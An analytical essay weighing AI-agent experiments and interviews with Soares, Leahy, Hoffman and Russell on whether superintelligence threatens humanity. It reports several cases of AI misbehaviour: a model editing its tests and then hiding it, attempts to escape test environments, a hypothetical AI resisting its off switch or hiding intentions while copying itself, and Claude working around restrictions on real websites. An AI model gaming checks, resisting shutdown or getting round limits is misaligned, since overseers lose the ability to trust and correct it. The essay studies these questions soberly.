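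Good records wouldn't have been enough if false results could get into them. Lean rejects an invalid proof, however confidently an agent presents it, so the other agents can safely build on whatever passes. Nothing similar checked Kyle's claim to a Stanford degree. Lean also establishes when a piece of work is finished, whereas five agents discussing a company offsite have no such endpoint and can keep proposing venues.

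Someone still has to check that the agents are proving the right statement, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong one. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the final theorem matched the standard Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They had a shared database and a list of 60 statements to prove, and one agent assigned work to the other 999. Martin's team also gave them 47 results from the earlier proof. The software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

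Automatic checking doesn't explain the whole difference from HurumoAI. The Fermat agents used newer models, and the original project generated about six billion tokens of output, far beyond a journalist's budget. The agents also worked from a known proof, while nobody had written instructions for making HurumoAI a success.

Programming falls somewhere between the two. Ratliff told Greenberg that code either works or doesn't, and that people can test it. But Greenberg wondered whether agents could handle a project of a million lines, where a small change can break something elsewhere. The Fermat proof was 13 times that size, but it only partly resolves his question. Once Lean has accepted a result, other agents can use it without considering how it was proved, whereas large commercial programs can rarely be divided into such independent parts.

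Ratliff nevertheless thought someone could build a valuable business with agents within months. He expected that person to be a programmer who left out the human resources department and everything else that had caused Ratliff trouble, and just had the agents write an app. Tests could catch many mistakes in the code, but the founder would still need an idea for something people wanted.

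## Nate Soares and Adam Russell on whether AI threatens human survival

In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said that building superhuman AI anytime soon, with anything like present methods, would be "a death sentence." He thinks death is the outcome we should expect, and he complained that people often mishear him as warning of a tiny risk that deserves a lot of attention.

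His argument has four steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and don't design them part by part. This is an observation.
2. Training can leave a system with drives that nobody intended. The odd behavior Soares cites is an observation, but attributing it to drives is an interpretation, and expecting such drives to survive in smarter systems is a prediction.
3. AI will become far more capable than people. This is a prediction.
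4. A superintelligence with unintended drives would use the world's resources for its own ends and leave no room for humans. This is also a prediction.

If all four are right, building a superintelligence is likely to be fatal.

### From training to unintended drives

Few people dispute the first step of the argument. Engineers write the training software and choose the data, but training sets the billions of numbers that make up the model. Soares said that when a model tries to escape from a test environment, nobody can find the line of code responsible and switch it off.

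He explains the second step by comparing training to evolution. When sugar and fat were scarce, a taste for them led our ancestors to eat healthily, so natural selection favored that taste without giving them any particular wish to be healthy. The difference hardly mattered until people could make junk food like Oreos. Soares thinks helpful chatbots are still at the earlier stage, where an unintended drive and the intended one produce nearly the same behavior.

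He suspects that hallucinations come from such a drive. If a user asks for a legal brief, a model trained to predict text will produce something close to what a lawyer would write. A brief full of invented cases resembles a real one much more than "I don't know" does, so the model may invent cases even when the user forbids it. But Marcus attributes the same behavior to the lack of a record in which the model could look things up, an explanation that doesn't involve a drive.

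Soares gave a better example, from a model he thought was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would edit the tests its program was supposed to pass, apologize when a user objected, then do it again and hide it better. The hiding suggests the model had registered what the user wanted and did something else anyway. Still, training rewards a model for passing tests, and cheating on them is very different from having a lasting goal that it would pursue in every situation.

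### Whether good behavior is reassuring

Greenberg raised many of his objections on behalf of other people, often with a phrase like "some people might say." Speaking for himself, he asked why later training isn't enough to make a model behave as developers want, since they give it examples of good answers, have people rate its output and write instructions for it. Soares replied that trying is different from succeeding, and that retraining tends to replace one set of strange drives with another. After Elon Musk tried to make his chatbot Grok less "woke," it started calling itself Mecha-Hitler. This shows that retraining can go badly wrong, but we can't infer from one case how often it does.

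Greenberg, speaking for people who are more hopeful, pointed to the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-5, which he himself also called huge. Soares answered that two theories predict this improvement. The models may increasingly care about the right things, or they may care about odd things that happen to produce good behavior during training. If both theories predict polite answers equally well, seeing more polite answers won't help anyone choose between them.

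This is a good reply to someone who relies on ordinary conversations. But Soares counts the failures as evidence for odd drives, so fewer failures should count as evidence against such drives. He expects developers to hide the problem by training away whichever failures they notice. The most informative cases would therefore be those nobody had trained the model to handle.

Another person who answered Greenberg's call for questions objected that climate scientists analyze data and build models, while people worried about AI make hand-wavy theoretical arguments. Soares compared the problem to testing a would-be dictator by letting him run a village for a week. A future despot would behave as well as an honest man, because he would want the army afterward. Soares conceded that he had no meaningful statistics but thought the burden of proof belonged to those rushing to build smarter machines.

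The village story shows why a reassuring test is hard to design, but not how large the risk is. Soares says it is extremely high. If the companies bear the burden of proof, even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would justify great caution. Soares mentioned that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton publicly gives a figure of at least 10 percent and has said his own estimate is nearer 50. Both figures are alarming, but neither means that catastrophe is certain.

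### Whether progress will stop in time

Greenberg also raised the common view that AI progress will flatten out. He didn't find it very comforting, since even people who expect superintelligence in 100 years can hardly be confident that it won't come in 10 or 20.

Soares hopes AI progress will plateau. He leans toward thinking superintelligence will need another technical insight beyond LLMs, a view close to that of Marcus, who also worries about later AI. But such insights can come quickly. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, systems like it didn't look likely to lead to general intelligence, and LLMs arrived a couple of years later. Soares added that chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. A modest change in a mind can evidently make an enormous difference, and nobody knows where the next threshold is.

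This is a strong answer to anyone who is sure there is plenty of time. It doesn't show that superintelligence is close, and Soares didn't claim to know. He said he could tell a story in which people have less than two years left and another in which they have 12. In the interview he still listed harder kinds of mathematical reasoning among the things AI couldn't do, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 13 months later.

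### Whether a superintelligence would leave room for people

The fourth step depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims. Greenberg gave the example of an AI that is asked a scientific question and may start gathering resources for its studies, although nobody told it to. Soares thinks almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and computers, so a superintelligence would keep building until people had nowhere to live. He thinks it would do this without hating people, just as builders don't hate the ants under a skyscraper.

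Greenberg also had doubts, saying that people sometimes decide they have enough and that the AIs in the film *Her* leave. Soares answered that a person who gives up on a career usually wants more of something else, such as time with family, and that most people would have wishes if they met a genie. He said somebody could build an AI without ambition, but companies aren't trying to because it wouldn't be profitable.

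The point about profit is the most convincing. Ratliff's agents were a nuisance to him because they did nothing until a message arrived. But a system can finish long tasks without wanting unlimited resources. Still, even a modest goal can give an AI some reason to expand. If it is 99.9 percent sure of its answer, another data center might make it 99.99 percent sure. Whether it would take land from people to build one depends on whether it sees any reason not to harm them. Soares assumes that it wouldn't care about people at all, or not in the right way.

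Greenberg questioned that assumption too, asking whether further training might leave an AI caring about people at least partly. Soares thought it might, but expected the AI to remake people to suit its other preferences, as humans who were fond of wolves bred them into dogs. This would still count as AI doom if people permanently lost control of their future. But dogs and some wolves are still alive, so the comparison supports a loss of control more than the extinction predicted in the title of Soares's book.

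### Why not switch it off?

Greenberg, again relaying other people's objections, asked why humanity couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. Soares would like governments to install off switches in every data center, but he doesn't think they would be enough, because he expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it has copied itself elsewhere.

Greenberg (2023), in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, put the same common objection to Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. In the older of Leahy's two answers, somebody tells a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible, then reaches for its off button when it starts smashing through walls. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is off, so it stops the person from pressing the button, and it doesn't need consciousness or a will to live to do so.

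Rewarding the robot for being off doesn't easily fix this. Suppose making coffee is worth one point. If shutdown is worth nothing, the robot stops people from pressing the off button, but if shutdown is worth two points, it would press the button itself instead of making the coffee. Soares told Greenberg that MIRI had searched for simple mathematical models of an AI that lets people correct it, and that researchers kept finding flaws in the proposed solutions.

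Leahy's newer answer was that people won't press the off switch. Companies' stock prices depend on deploying AI widely, and hobbyists run models on their own computers. Greenberg supported the point, adding that the danger would remain if only 90 percent of companies had an off switch.

These replies show that an off switch alone won't make AI safe. But the coffee story depends on the machine being single-minded, and a chatbot trained on many kinds of request may not be. Leahy's newer answer doesn't depend on that, but it describes choices that companies and governments could still change.

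### Reid Hoffman's case for going faster

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, came closer than Russell to rejecting the doom argument, although he didn't rule out the danger. Greenberg (2023), in *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?*, asked him why he wanted to speed up AI. Hoffman said that every month of delay kept medical assistants and tutors from billions of people who lacked doctors or good schools. He also thought that the leading companies cared about safety and that larger models were proving easier to align, though he considered this last claim more than a hypothesis but not proven.

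If Hoffman is right about alignment, Soares's second step becomes less worrying as models grow. Greenberg, speaking for himself, objected that failures also become more dangerous. If a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one but each failure does 100 times the damage, the expected damage is ten times as high. Hoffman called this a great point and said his main worry was AI in the hands of bad actors. His reply covers only part of the objection, because the failures Soares fears don't require bad intentions.

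Hoffman thought superintelligence was too far off and too uncertain to plan around a single story. People can also tell a story about an angry volcano god, he said, and that doesn't make it true. Current methods might reach a limit, or they might produce savants that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. An AI might also see itself as part of the human pack. This is a fair criticism of Soares's confidence, but uncertainty about whether a technology will kill everyone is not a good reason to build it faster. Hoffman wanted developers to approach self-improving AI very carefully, and perhaps never to build it.

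Greenberg asked whether Hoffman was just more willing to take risks, since few people would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Hoffman replied that somebody would build the technology anyway, and that if careful companies paused, careless ones would take the lead. This is an argument against a voluntary pause, but Soares wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Governments would monitor the specialized chips and huge data centers that training requires. If a country refused to comply and diplomacy failed, they would use sabotage to stop it. The ban would also bind careless companies, if governments could agree on it and enforce it.

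The two men also disagree about learning from mistakes. Hoffman thinks developers discover many problems only by releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Soares thinks this method fails with superintelligence because nobody gets a second try. He told Greenberg that even a single careful international project would kill everyone, because people's first theories are always a little off.

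### Russell's middle position

Adam Russell told Clearer Thinking that he finds catastrophe and enormous benefit equally plausible. He trained as an anthropologist and directs the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. He calls his view "apocaloptimism," a word he coined to cover both the apocalyptics and the techno-optimists. He expects AI to change the world dramatically, not to produce a mild outcome between the two forecasts. He thinks people can still influence the direction of that change and that everyone should therefore get involved.

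Greenberg asked, on listeners' behalf, why AI couldn't just make people a bit more productive. Russell said this might be right, but he found it less plausible than the extremes because AI can learn and make decisions, and because engineers are improving it so fast. Those are good reasons to expect large effects, but they don't show that the effects will be mostly good or mostly terrible. Earlier technologies with large effects have often done a lot of both good and harm.

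Russell named two camps, and Greenberg divided opinion into four. Greenberg put Yudkowsky with those who expect an apocalypse and Ray Kurzweil with those who expect something like paradise. He thought a third camp, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, regards AI as an important tool that won't transform everything. The fourth camp worries that AI is eroding things of value, for example through biased algorithms. Russell accepted these categories and added the "warriors" described by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who want to build AI before an adversary does.

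Garrison Lovely, a guest on Clearer Thinking in June 2024, distinguished three sides: AI safety people who fear for human survival, AI ethics people who focus on present harms, and boosters who want to build AI as fast as possible. He argued that the safety and ethics sides had more in common with each other than with the boosters.

Russell also wants those two sides to work together. Paraphrasing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said people should stop trying to make AI safe and start making safe AI. For a model that screens job applicants, this would mean designing it from the start so that people can see how it reaches a decision, rather than finishing it, having testers provoke it into bad behavior and patching what they find. Adam Russell thinks this will take architectures other than pure deep learning, ones that have some grasp of cause and effect and can monitor their own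 reasoning. The same transparency could expose a bias against some applicants today and a dangerous drive in a later system.

Greenberg asked where the two goals might diverge. Russell conceded that people could deal with the near-term problems and still be surprised by AGI. So although the overlap is useful, work on bias won't necessarily prevent a catastrophe.

None of this disputes Soares's first step as a description of current AI, but Russell wants to make it false of future AI. Soares agrees that this is possible in principle, and told Greenberg that a much more comprehensible kind of AI might be one way for things to go well, but he doesn't expect it in time. He stopped doing technical alignment research mainly because the rest of the field was moving so much faster. Russell, too, says that engineering is moving faster than safety science, but he doesn't conclude that development has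 to stop.

### Individual and collective intelligence

Russell comes closest to disputing Soares when he talks about what intelligence is. Soares says something came together in human minds that let people build a civilization. Russell gives more credit to people's ability to learn from each other and store what they learn. On Clearer Thinking, he proposed measuring "quorum intelligence," or QI, instead of IQ. A person's QI would reflect the network of people and tools they can draw on. Greenberg pointed out that it would also depend on whether they used the network, and Russell added that they should contribute to it too. Russell admitted the idea was badly underdeveloped.

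He has firmer evidence that groups forecast better when their members think differently. If three forecasters are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. If they all think alike, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, no more often than one forecaster alone.

Russell would therefore ask whether ChatGPT makes a whole community smarter, as well as whether it helps one person write faster. He also thinks the biggest problems with AI are coordination problems, such as deciding whose values it should follow. He thinks people may need AI to help them find out what they agree on.

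If Russell is right about where human power comes from, Soares's comparison with chimpanzees is weaker. A machine with a somewhat better mind than ours wouldn't automatically gain the advantage that humans got from thousands of years of shared knowledge. This casts doubt on one argument for Soares's third step but doesn't refute the step itself. LLMs start with much of what people have written down, and AI systems can form groups too. Copies of one model would tend to repeat each other's mistakes, but they could still have the advantage in coordination that Greenberg described to Patel. Russell didn't use collective intelligence to argue that humans would stay in control, nor did he say that a superintelligence with unintended drives would be harmless.

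### Claude's actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Soares could fairly cite this as behavior that nobody asked for and that the model's developer had tried hard to prevent. Getting around a barrier to finish a task is also a small example of what he expects from a system that treats human limits as obstacles. But it isn't evidence of an alien goal, because a model can also work around a restriction when it is too persistent about the task somebody gave it. That problem needs a different remedy than a hidden goal would.

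Hoffman could reply that a developer found the problem while the damage was small and changed its practice, which is how he thinks AI becomes safer. That is fair for current models, but people might not get the same chance with a superintelligence. The report also supports Russell's complaint about testing finished systems. Cutting off internet access protects outside websites from the tests, but it doesn't make the model more likely to stop when it should.
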